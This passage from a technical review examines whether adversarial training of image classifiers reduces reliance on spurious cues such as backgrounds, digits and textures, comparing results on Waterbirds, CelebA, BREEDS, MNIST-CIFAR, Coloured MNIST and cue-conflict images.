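Groups with high loss therefore gain influence. If one group's loss stays at 1.5 and another's at 0.2, the first group's weight grows 3.7 times as much as the second's over 100 updates each.

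One version also multiplies each step of the attack by the group's weight. Chiu and Ma used an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, or about 0.0078, and five steps of size 0.01. As they wrote the algorithm, five steps cannot move an image to the edge of the budget if its group's weight is below about 0.16, so the groups the network already handles well face weaker attacks.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on unattacked images for each design. Chiu and Ma started every model from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it further on the biased dataset.

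| Design | Attack used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen robust features (Moayeri and colleagues) | On ImageNet only: ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 to 5, or ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 to 8/255 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Standard training (Chiu and Ma) | None | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Group DRO, two entries | None | 86.2% and 85.8% | 86.6% and 90.8% |
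| Adversarial group DRO, same attack for all groups | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Adversarial group DRO, attack scaled by group weight | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.1% | 86.6% |

Adversarial training alone raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Waterbirds and 2.5 on CelebA. Average accuracy stayed at 97.3% on Waterbirds and rose from 95.8% to 96.0% on CelebA. Lower clean accuracy, which confounded the ImageNet-9 tests, therefore does not confound these results.

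The gains are too small to be strong evidence. If the worst groups are the rarest ones, the CelebA figure depends on 180 test pictures of blond men, and 2.5 points amounts to four or five of them. The sampling error on each accuracy is about 3.3 points for CelebA and 1.7 for Waterbirds. Chiu and Ma gave no error bars for repeated training runs, but their table contains a hint of how large the variation might be. It has two entries for group DRO without attacks. By their description, these should differ only in how the attack works, so with no attack they should be the same method, yet they differ by 4.2 points on CelebA.

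Chiu and Ma also gave their standard models an unusual advantage by stopping training at the epoch with the best robust metrics on the validation set, which requires group labels. This may be why their standard model reached 70.5% on CelebA, while the best of 78 standard models that Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained in the same year reached only 51%. On Waterbirds, the standard ResNet-50 of Izmailov and colleagues reached 68.8%, also below Chiu and Ma's 73.5%. Choices such as when to stop training may therefore matter more than whether the network was trained against this attack.

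So direct adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ budget did not clearly increase or reduce reliance on the spurious attribute. Small effects would fit Wang and colleagues' Gaussian mixture model, in which weak attacks changed accuracy on balanced data only slightly. Both theories predict a more consistent increase in reliance for ℓ2 attacks, but a search found no worst-group results for ℓ2 adversarial training on Waterbirds or CelebA.

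Training on other kinds of altered images can have a larger effect. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 12% higher than with standard training.

### What attacks add to group DRO

Group labels affected worst-group accuracy much more than attacks did. Group DRO, which uses these labels, raised it by 12 to 20 points over standard training, with or without adversarial examples. When attacks of equal strength for all groups were added, worst-group accuracy was 86.2% on Waterbirds and 86.6% on CelebA. Scaling the attacks by group weight brought Waterbirds to 89.1%, but CelebA stayed at 86.6%, 4.2 points below the better of the two results without attacks.

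Even the Waterbirds gain may exist only because the baseline was undertuned. Chiu and Ma mostly used standard settings from earlier work. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists ordinary group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, both higher than adversarial group DRO.

Combining adversarial training with group DRO has a clearer benefit when the test images are also attacked. On CelebA, adversarial training alone gave 95.1% average accuracy under attack but only 37.7% in the worst group. Group-weighted adversarial group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 83.8%, while average accuracy fell slightly to 93.5%. Adversarial training alone had mostly protected the common groups, and using group labels extended that protection to the rare ones.

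The Waterbirds figures under attack are harder to trust. For adversarial training alone, Chiu and Ma report 38.3% average accuracy under attack and 55.5% in the worst group. A single model can't have both under the same attack, because average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. The two numbers may come from different epochs, since Chiu and Ma chose epochs by their validation metrics.

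### Whether the features or the final layer are at fault

A network can fail on waterbirds on land because its features do not describe the bird well enough, or because its final layer gives the background too much weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues separated these causes for standard models with a procedure called deep feature reweighting. They kept the features but replaced the final layer with one trained on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The background does not predict the label in this balanced set, so using it would not improve the new layer's accuracy. If worst-group accuracy is then high, the features already contained the information about the bird.

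In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that retraining the final layer of a standard ResNet-50 raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with group DRO started at 90.6% and scored 90% after retraining, so group DRO had mainly improved how the network weighted its features rather than the features themselves.

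*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrained the final layer on held-out data that was balanced by class but not by group. This improved worst-group accuracy even when minority images were about as scarce in the held-out data as in the training set. Some of a probe's failures on Waterbirds may therefore come from class imbalance, since 77% of the training images show landbirds.

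*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55% by retraining the final layer on balanced groups, but questioned whether this removes every spurious feature from the model's decisions. On photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured patch beside the lesion is the spurious cue, the same procedure improved performance on malignant lesions without a patch but made it considerably worse on benign ones without a patch.

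Izmailov and colleagues took ImageNet features from a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, trained only a final layer on balanced groups, and obtained 88.2% worst-group accuracy. This is the result most relevant to robust models. Moayeri and colleagues also trained new final layers on frozen ImageNet features, but they used the biased images. The gaps they report therefore combine the effect of the features with the effect of training the final layer on images where the background helps predict the label.

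Repeating the procedure of Izmailov and colleagues on a robust ResNet-50 would distinguish between the two explanations. If worst-group accuracy were near 88%, the robust features would still describe birds well, and the larger gaps would come from how a biased final layer weights them. A much lower figure would mean that adversarial training had removed information about the bird. The experiment would take little work, because the robust networks are public and the Waterbirds validation set has enough images to use 133 from each group.

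A search found no study that has done this. Izmailov and colleagues compared supervised pretraining, three methods that learn without labels, and no pretraining, but not adversarial pretraining. They found that, across standard networks, higher average accuracy on Waterbirds went with higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. If robust networks follow that trend, those with lower average accuracy should also have somewhat lower worst-group accuracy.

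### BREEDS: new subclasses at test time

The nearest available evidence on retrained layers comes from a different kind of test, *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which grouped ImageNet classes into broader ones and split the original classes in each between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then have to recognise a Great Pyrenees or a papillon as a dog. The training classes form the source domain and the test classes form the target domain.

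ENTITY-13 has 13 broad classes, such as "bird" and "furniture", each with ten subclasses for training and ten for testing. LIVING-17 has 17 narrower classes of animal, each with two subclasses for training and two for testing. The researchers trained ResNets against ℓ2 attacks with budgets (ε) of 0.5 and 1, as well as standard ResNets (ε = 0). They then retrained each network's final layer on target images. The last column below shows what they call relative accuracy, target accuracy before retraining divided by source accuracy.

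| Task and network | ε | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, final layer retrained | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13, ResNet-18 | 0 | 90.9% | 61.5% | 76.7% | 67.7% |
| | 0.5 | 89.2% | 61.1% | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| | 1.0 | 88.5% | 58.5% | 73.4% | 66.2% |
| ENTITY-13, ResNet-50 | 0 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 68.3% |
| | 0.5 | 89.9% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| | 1.0 | 89.7% | 61.2% | 78.6% | 68.2% |
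| LIVING-17, ResNet-18 | 0 | 92.0% | 58.2% | 83.4% | 63.3% |
| | 0.5 | 90.4% | 55.8% | 83.0% | 61.7% |
| | 1.0 | 88.6% | 53.9% | 80.9% | 60.9% |
| LIVING-17, ResNet-50 | 0 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 63.0% |
| | 0.5 | 90.8% | 56.0% | 87.2% | 61.6% |
| | 1.0 | 89.6% | 54.6% | 85.6% | 61.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals on target accuracy are about ±1.2 points for ENTITY-13 and ±2.4 for LIVING-17, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The three-point drop for ResNet-18 on ENTITY-13 at a budget of 1 is one of the few that are clearly larger than the margin of error.

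Santurkar and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks often keep a larger share of their accuracy on new subclasses than standard networks do, though never by more than a few percentage points. Their results support this only moderately. Including two other tasks they ran, they compared a robust network with its standard counterpart sixteen times, and the robust network had higher relative accuracy in about half of the comparisons. Its largest gain was 1.9 points and its largest loss was 2.4.

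However, relative accuracy slightly understates how well robust networks handle the shift. Among standard networks, those with lower source accuracy usually kept a smaller share of it on the target images. A robust network that keeps the same share as a more accurate standard one therefore does slightly better than its source accuracy would predict. The overall effect of adversarial training in BREEDS is close to zero.

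Accuracy after retraining the layers is more informative. On LIVING-17, retraining raised the standard ResNet-50 by 27.7 points and the robust one trained with a budget of 0.5 by 31.3, which moved the robust network from behind to slightly ahead. At that budget, the robust ResNet-50 outperformed its standard counterpart on all four tasks, but the robust ResNet-18 did worse than its own on all of them. Mild adversarial training left the larger network with features at least as useful for the new subclasses as those of a standard model. This weakens the idea that robust features always lose information about the object, but BREEDS includes no budget above 1, whereas the probes on Waterbirds went up to 5.

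It also differs from deep feature reweighting, where the final layer learns to ignore a known spurious attribute by training on images with balanced groups. A final layer trained on images from the target domain learns what the new subclasses look like, and may also learn any background that goes with them.

BREEDS measures how well a network recognises unfamiliar members of a category it has learned, and reliance on spurious features is only one possible cause of a drop in accuracy. The core features also change along with the subclasses. A papillon has large, fringed ears and a small body, so a network that had learned only about the bodies of bloodhounds and Pekinese could fail to recognise it even if it ignored the background. Relying on backgrounds might even improve accuracy if dogs of every breed tend to appear on lawns and sofas.

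### Adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models

All the robust networks above learned from labelled images, but much recent work on robust vision concerns CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and it classifies an image by finding the class description whose text representation is closest to the image's. Researchers can make the image network robust by fine-tuning it on attacked images.

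*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two ways to train image models for adversarial robustness. TeCoA makes zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the test classes, much more robust, but it generalises poorly to image tasks outside its fine-tuning data. FARE instead trains the image network to keep its original representations even when the image is attacked, and it loses little performance on clean images when the network is part of a larger model.

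FARE aims to reproduce CLIP's original representations, so if CLIP's representation of a gull on a lawn partly encodes the lawn, FARE's probably will too. FARE would then rely on backgrounds about as much as the original CLIP does. TeCoA isn't trained to match the original representations, so its effect is harder to predict.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models are on minority groups. A search for such results from 2024 to 2026 found none. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, reports results on ImageNet and other datasets, including flowers, cars, pets and satellite images, but not on Waterbirds or CelebA. *FairerCLIP* measured the worst-group accuracy of ordinary CLIP models on both of those, so a suitable test already exists.

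## Experiments with planted cues and with attacks aimed at the cue

In Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, nobody knows how large the background cue is compared with the attacker's budget. Some researchers have avoided this problem by planting cues of known size in the training data, or by changing the attack so that it can alter the cue. Most of their results are consistent with the idea that adversarial training suppresses a cue only if the attacker can change it enough to make it a poor predictor of the label. The linear theory of Moayeri and colleagues includes a similar idea, stated in terms of the scale of a spurious feature.

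### Simplicity bias in slab data

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the easiest pattern, using datasets in which several features predict the label but some need a more complicated rule than others. It defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone.

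Each feature is a single number. In a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate along the number line. A five-slab feature has five such stretches and needs four linear pieces to separate the classes, and a seven-slab feature needs six.

To find out which features a network used, the team randomised some of them by replacing their values in each example with those from another example chosen at random, so that these features no longer predicted the label. The network depends entirely on the randomised features if accuracy falls to 50%, and ignores them if accuracy doesn't change.

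Networks with standard training used only the simplest feature. In one dataset, a linear feature and 49 five-slab features all predicted the label perfectly, yet randomising every slab feature made no difference to the predictions. The same happened with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear feature. Even when the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each seven-slab feature could give 100%, the networks still used only the linear one and were right about 95% of the time.

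Shah and colleagues then tested whether ℓ2 adversarial training would change this. They used ten five-slab features with narrow gaps between the classes and ten seven-slab features with wider gaps. A classifier that uses all the five-slab features has a margin of 0.30, meaning it can withstand any attack with a budget below that. Using all twenty features raises the margin to about 0.62. Above a budget of 0.30, a fully robust classifier therefore has to use the more complex seven-slab features too.

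At budgets below 0.30, successfully trained networks became robust by combining several five-slab features. Randomising those features reduced accuracy to 50%, while randomising the seven-slab features had no effect. At 0.30 and above, training collapsed, and the networks had only 50% accuracy even on clean data. Networks with 200 units per layer had already collapsed at a budget of 0.2. Widening the layers to 1,000 units allowed successful training up to 0.25, but 2,000 units brought no further gain.

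The results below 0.30 fit the condition, since the attacker could not overturn the simple features and the networks kept using them. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse above 0.30 to difficulties with optimisation, so it does not show which features a successfully trained network would have used. It does show that letting the attacker overturn a cue is not enough to make a network use the alternative if the network cannot learn that alternative during training.

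### A digit stacked on a photograph

The same team made an image version called MNIST-CIFAR. Each picture has a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Either half of each picture, the digit or the photograph, is enough to predict the label. A GoogLeNet that saw only the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly. But standard networks trained on the full pictures used only the digit. Shah and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing on this task. A ResNet-50 scored 1.00 with the photographs randomised and 0.50 with the digits randomised. Three other kinds of network scored between 0.51 and 0.53 with the digits randomised.

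They then trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks on the whole picture, with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy under attack rose from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, but the team reported that the networks still ignored the photographs. The table for this experiment lists accuracies of about 50% with randomised photographs, which would mean that the networks ignored the digits instead. The label is probably a mistake, because the same column also lists about 50% for standard networks, which scored perfectly with randomised photographs in the earlier tests.

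The digit stayed readable under attack because of the size of the budget. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, with pixel values near 0 or 1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.3 turns black into dark grey and white into light grey, so a network can still read the digit by checking whether each value is above or below one half. Photographs have much finer differences in brightness and colour, and 0.3 is almost ten times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the attack damaged the photograph more than the digit. The digit alone also gave 98% to 99% accuracy under attack, so learning about cars and trucks could improve the network's accuracy only slightly.

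### Letting the attacker change only the digit

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, replied that adversarial training can remove reliance on the digit with the right threat model. They let the attacker change every digit pixel by up to 1, the full range from black to white, but not the photograph. The attacker could then turn a zero into a one, or anything else, while the label stayed the same.

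The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with randomised digits. "Whole-image attack" refers to the training Shah and colleagues had used.

| Network | Test images | Standard training | Whole-image attack | Digit-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| VGG-16 | Digits randomised | 49.1% | 51.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.9% | 89.7% |
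| ResNet-50 | Digits randomised | 48.9% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | Digits randomised | 48.8% | 49.2% | 90.8% |

With the digit-only attack, randomising the digits reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so the networks had almost stopped using them. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8 to 10 points because the photographs are harder to classify.

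To use this method, Tao and colleagues had to know which pixels contained the cue and decide that the network should learn from the photograph. Anyone who knows this much could crop out the digit instead. The GoogLeNet that Shah and colleagues trained on the photographs alone was more accurate than any of these networks, although it was a different kind of network. The experiment is more useful as evidence about how adversarial training works than as a practical remedy.

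Work on standard training suggests why the choice of threat model matters so much. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data whose correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. A third input is a spurious cue that nearly always matches the label. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the common examples with a large margin, learning slows, and it never properly learns the correct rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on the others.

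Their proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink toward zero. When the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule, though it does not forget the cue. They did not study adversarial training, but the mechanism suggests it might help when an attack overturns the cue, because the loss then stays high and training keeps moving the network toward other features. If the cue survives the attack, as the digit did under a budget of 0.3, the loss becomes small and training no longer has this effect.

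Adjusting simplicity bias directly may not solve both problems either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, in experiments with CLIP models, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image and robustness to attacks benefit from different degrees of simplicity bias.

### Why the budget matters

Tao and colleagues developed their argument for a security problem. Someone secretly makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that a model trained on them will do badly on clean ones. Let *D* be the original data and *D̂* the altered data. If the attacker in adversarial training can undo every one of these changes, then

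$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the original images, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the altered ones. The inequality holds because the attacker can change each altered image back into its original, so the loss on the original cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A small adversarial loss on the altered data therefore guarantees a small ordinary loss on the originals. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker's budget is too small to undo the alteration.

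This argument applies to MNIST-CIFAR when the alteration is a change of digit. With a budget of 1 on the digit pixels, the attacker can turn any digit into any other, so the guarantee covers images with any digit.

Tao and colleagues also planted faint cues in CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they gave each class its own random pattern and added it to every training image of that class. The pattern is spurious because it predicts the label perfectly in training but is absent from the test images. When the pattern changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 with standard training scored 10.1% on clean test images, about the same as guessing. With ℓ∞ adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, it scored 84.6%, close to the 85.2% from adversarial training on clean images. Training on random noise gave only 27.6%.

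This is strong evidence that adversarial training can remove a spurious feature. The gain of more than 74 points is far larger than any effect in the tests with real backgrounds, but the pattern was very small and the attacker could cancel it completely.

In further experiments with ℓ2 attacks, the team planted patterns with a budget of 0.5 and varied the budget for adversarial training. A training budget of about 0.1 was enough to greatly reduce the effect of the random patterns. For patterns designed to resemble features that a network already used, the best budget was about 0.4. These results show that adversarial training does not always have to cancel a cue completely. Weakening it can be enough if other features then become more useful for predicting the label.

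Their simplified model shows how partial weakening works. It has two classes, one strong feature with an average signal of 1, and many faint features, each with an average signal of η. All have independent noise of equal size. Suppose someone strengthens each faint signal to 3η in the training data. The best standard classifier weights each feature in proportion to its signal, so it now gives the faint features three times their proper weight.

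An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η reduces every signal by 2η. The strong signal becomes 1 − 2η, and the faint signals return to η. With η = 0.01, the weights are then in the ratio 0.98 to 0.01, close to the correct 1 to 0.01. The robust classifier still uses the faint features, which are useful in the original data, but no longer gives them too much weight. If the added signal were much larger than the budget, most of the excess weight would remain.

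### Attacks limited to the background

For ordinary photographs, the closest counterpart to the digit-only attack is one that changes only the background. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) first tested such an attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The attack could change only the area outside a box drawn around the object. On nine images, the network's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class dropped out of its top ten predictions for every image. Small background changes can therefore fool a standard network, but nine images are too few to show how often this happens.

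They then trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, letting the attacker change pixel values by up to 0.3 each. As a simple substitute for locating the object, they treated the middle of each picture as the object and the rest as background. The table gives the loss of the CIFAR-10 networks (lower is better).

| Training | Clean images | Attack on the whole image | Attack on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
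| Standard | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Whole-image attack | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Background-only attack | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Training against background attacks protected the network against those attacks but gave little protection when the attacker could also change the middle of the image. This fits the condition, because the network mainly learned to resist changes where the attacker had made them. Unlike whole-image training, the method did not raise the loss on clean images. The improvement over standard training was only 1.6%, and Rothberg and colleagues reported no variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

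These experiments did not test whether the network relied less on backgrounds when a real background changed. A network could resist the attack by using the background's broad colours instead of its fine patterns, although an attack budget of 0.3 is large enough to alter many colours too. Testing these networks on objects against new backgrounds would show whether they had learned to ignore the background or only to resist altered versions of familiar ones.

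### Perturbations aimed at a gender classifier

Some cues have no fixed location. In a photograph of a face, gender affects the hair, skin and shape of the face, so no one can mark a region for the attacker to change. Researchers can instead train a second classifier to detect the cue, then alter each image to fool that classifier.

In *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox*, Zhang and Sang (2020) used this method to balance training data. For example, if most smiling faces in a dataset belong to women, small changes to the images can make a gender classifier label some of them as male. Training on these images weakens the link between gender and smiling. They warned that the changes can also affect the features that show a smile, which makes the images less useful for the main task of detecting smiles.

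Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024) build on this approach in *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement*. Their gender classifier and main classifier share every layer except the last. They alter images to attack the gender classifier, then fine-tune the main classifier on both the original and altered images with the original labels. They make alterations of several sizes and sort the images in each batch by how difficult they are for the main classifier.

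On CelebA, the difference in equalised odds measures how much the main classifier's error rates differ between men and women, with zero meaning equal rates. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 with one-step attacks (the fast gradient sign method) and projected gradient descent.

| Task | Gap before | Gap after, one-step attack | Gap after, projected gradient descent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, one-step attack |
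|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 84.29% | 91.91% |
| Big nose | 0.332 | 0.354 | 0.374 | 80.77% | 82.05% |
| Wavy hair | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.383 | 81.15% | 82.01% |

The gap shrank clearly only for smiles. It grew for big noses, and whether it grew or shrank for wavy hair depended on the attack. On LFW, another set of face photographs, the gap shrank on all three tasks tested.

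Even the result for smiles may not come entirely from the attack. Accuracy rose by more than seven points, which suggests that the original classifier needed more training. The main comparisons do not include a classifier given the same extra training on unaltered images, so they cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of extra training.

These experiments changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, far too little to alter someone's hair or the shape of their face. The changes could still fool the gender classifier because they altered the features the network used to detect gender. The condition therefore has to refer to those features rather than the visible cue. A classifier might learn to resist these small changes while still using the large visible differences between men and women.

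The results for noses and hair also show that fooling a cue classifier is not enough to make the main classifier ignore the cue. Gaps on these tasks were initially about four times as large, so the link with gender may have been harder to break. Or the attack may have disturbed features needed for the main task, a problem Zhang and Sang described. The method also requires gender labels, and Shukla and colleagues tested no other protected attribute.

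### One perturbation for each domain

Domain-wise adversarial training does not require anyone to locate or label the cue, but it does need training images from several domains, meaning sources or settings in which the cue behaves differently. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed using a single perturbation for all the images in a domain. With δ<sub>e</sub> as the perturbation for domain *e*, the objective is

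$$\min_{\theta}\sum_e\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta_e,y)\big]$$

Plain adversarial training chooses a separate change for every image. A single change shared across images cannot match the outline of each object, so Xin and colleagues expected it to act on what the images have in common, such as the broad green background in photographs of animals on grass.

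The difference between plain and domain-wise adversarial training is clearest when the perturbation budget ε is small. Plain training then adds a penalty of approximately ε times the average length of the loss gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. Domain-wise training averages the gradients over the domain before taking the length. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it on another, the two effects cancel in the domain-wise penalty, while both add to the plain one.

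Xin and colleagues used this to connect their method with invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features that support the same best classifier in every domain. They showed that the penalty used in practice for invariant risk minimisation is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty, apart from a term for the network's constants.

Their main test of a spurious cue was Coloured MNIST, where a network sorts digits into two classes and colour is the cue. In two of the three domains, colour usually predicts the label in the same way, and in the third the relationship is reversed. The researchers held out each domain in turn for testing and averaged the results. The table also includes universal adversarial training, which uses one perturbation for all domains.

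| Training | Average, settings chosen on the test domain | Reversed domain only, same choice | Average, settings chosen on training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 30.0% | 52.0% |
| Plain adversarial | 57.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Universal adversarial | 58.7% | 29.0% | 52.0% |
| Domain-wise adversarial | 68.4% | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

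Domain-wise training beat plain adversarial training by 10.5 points, but only when the researchers used data from the test domain to choose the settings and the final model. When they used only the training domains, it beat standard training by 0.1 points and scored 10.2% in the reversed domain, almost exactly what a classifier that used only colour would score. Even with test-domain data, it scored 47.5% in the reversed domain, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The method can reduce reliance on colour, but finding the settings that do so requires examples without the usual correlation.

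Xin and colleagues also searched different ranges, trying ℓ2 budgets of up to 100 for domain-wise training but only up to 10 for plain adversarial training. Even 10 is a large budget, because an average MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9. A plain attacker with that budget can remove the colour, but it can also erase the digit. The attack must therefore be able to change the cue while leaving the core feature usable.

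Tao and colleagues met this requirement by protecting the photograph. A shared perturbation may meet it because it cannot trace each digit. But sharing cannot be the full explanation, since universal training had the same range of budgets as domain-wise training and did no better than standard training. Using a different perturbation for each domain must also have mattered.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to photographs. On NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different settings, such as "on grass", accuracy was 72.1% with standard training, 70.5% with plain adversarial training and 72.6% with domain-wise training, with uncertainties of roughly one to two points. The ℓ2 budget for the domain-wise result was at most 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, this changes each value by less than 0.0003, while the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about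 0.004. A change this small cannot remove a background cue such as the green of grass. Larger budgets gave lower accuracy.

Xin and colleagues also trained on the MIXED-SAME images from ImageNet-9 and tested on MIXED-RAND, where backgrounds no longer match the objects. Domain-wise training scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%. With 4,185 test images, this difference is no larger than the sampling error of either score. All the training images belonged to one domain, so domain-wise training here amounted to universal adversarial training.

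### Concentration on a few pixels

Ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training does not target any particular cue, but it can greatly reduce the number of pixels a network relies on. In 2023, Duan and colleagues named this the inequality phenomenon. Researchers measure it with attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, and summarise these scores with the Gini index. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as *a*₁ to *a*<sub>n</sub>, the index is

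$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}$$

The index is 0 when every pixel contributes equally and close to 1 when a few pixels account for almost all the influence. If a fraction *p* of the pixels shared all the influence equally, the index would be 1 − *p*.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already applied the Gini index to attributions. It hypothesised that ℓ∞ adversarial training concentrates attributions more than directly penalising the sum of the absolute weights does, at similar accuracy. The linear theory predicts some concentration, because training against an ℓ∞ attack penalises that same sum, as the lasso does.

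The effect can be large. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Duan and colleagues, reports Gini values for ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. With one common attribution method, the value was 0.633 for a standard model and 0.936 for an adversarially trained one. A value of 0.633 would result if 37% of the pixels shared all the influence equally, and a value of 0.936 if only 6% did. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, the value rose only from 0.611 to 0.672. The paper's remedy, input gradient distillation, lowered the ImageNet-100 value for adversarial training to 0.829, so adversarial training does not have to produce such extreme concentration.

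A model that depends on few pixels may resist small attacks but fail in everyday use, when something covers those pixels or noise changes them by more than the limit used in training. But the Gini index does not show whether the influential pixels belong to the object or to its surroundings. ℓ∞ training favours high-contrast pixels because a small change cannot reverse them, and a spurious cue can also have high contrast, as the black-and-white digits in MNIST-CIFAR did.

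## Texture and fine pixel patterns

A small attack can reverse fine textures and faint pixel detail more easily than other patterns, so if adversarial training removes any unwanted cues from ordinary photographs, it should remove these. In tests on several kinds of network, robust models depend less on texture and more on outlines than standard models do. The difference is large and appears under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. But texture is often part of the object rather than a spurious cue, and a model that relies little on fur can still use a sofa to recognise the cat lying on it.

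### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a test of whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects by shape or by texture. The test uses style transfer to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually classify these images by shape, but a standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

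The usual test set has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, such as cat, bear, clock and keyboard. In 80 of them the shape and the texture come from the same class, so researchers leave those out. An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the class of the outline and as a texture decision if it names the class of the surface. Any other answer is ignored. With *n<sub>s</sub>* shape decisions and *n<sub>t</sub>* texture decisions,

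$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

A network whose labels match the shape in 200 images and the texture in 600 scores 0.25, regardless of how it labels the other 400. People score 0.96 on average.

Because the score is a ratio, it can rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at using shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also unclear. When 88 people in the same study were asked to name the two cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Tests that damage one cue at a time are therefore a useful check.

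### Damaging the texture or the shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 (photographs in 257 categories) and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures in 200 classes). On each dataset, they trained nine ResNet-18s adversarially, with various attacks and budgets, and two with standard training. They left one of the standard networks undertrained so that its accuracy on clean images was about as low as that of some robust networks. The background tests on ImageNet-9 had no such control.

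For two of the datasets, style transfer replaced the textures in the test images but kept the outlines. The "restyled" columns below show how many of a network's correct classifications stayed correct after this change.

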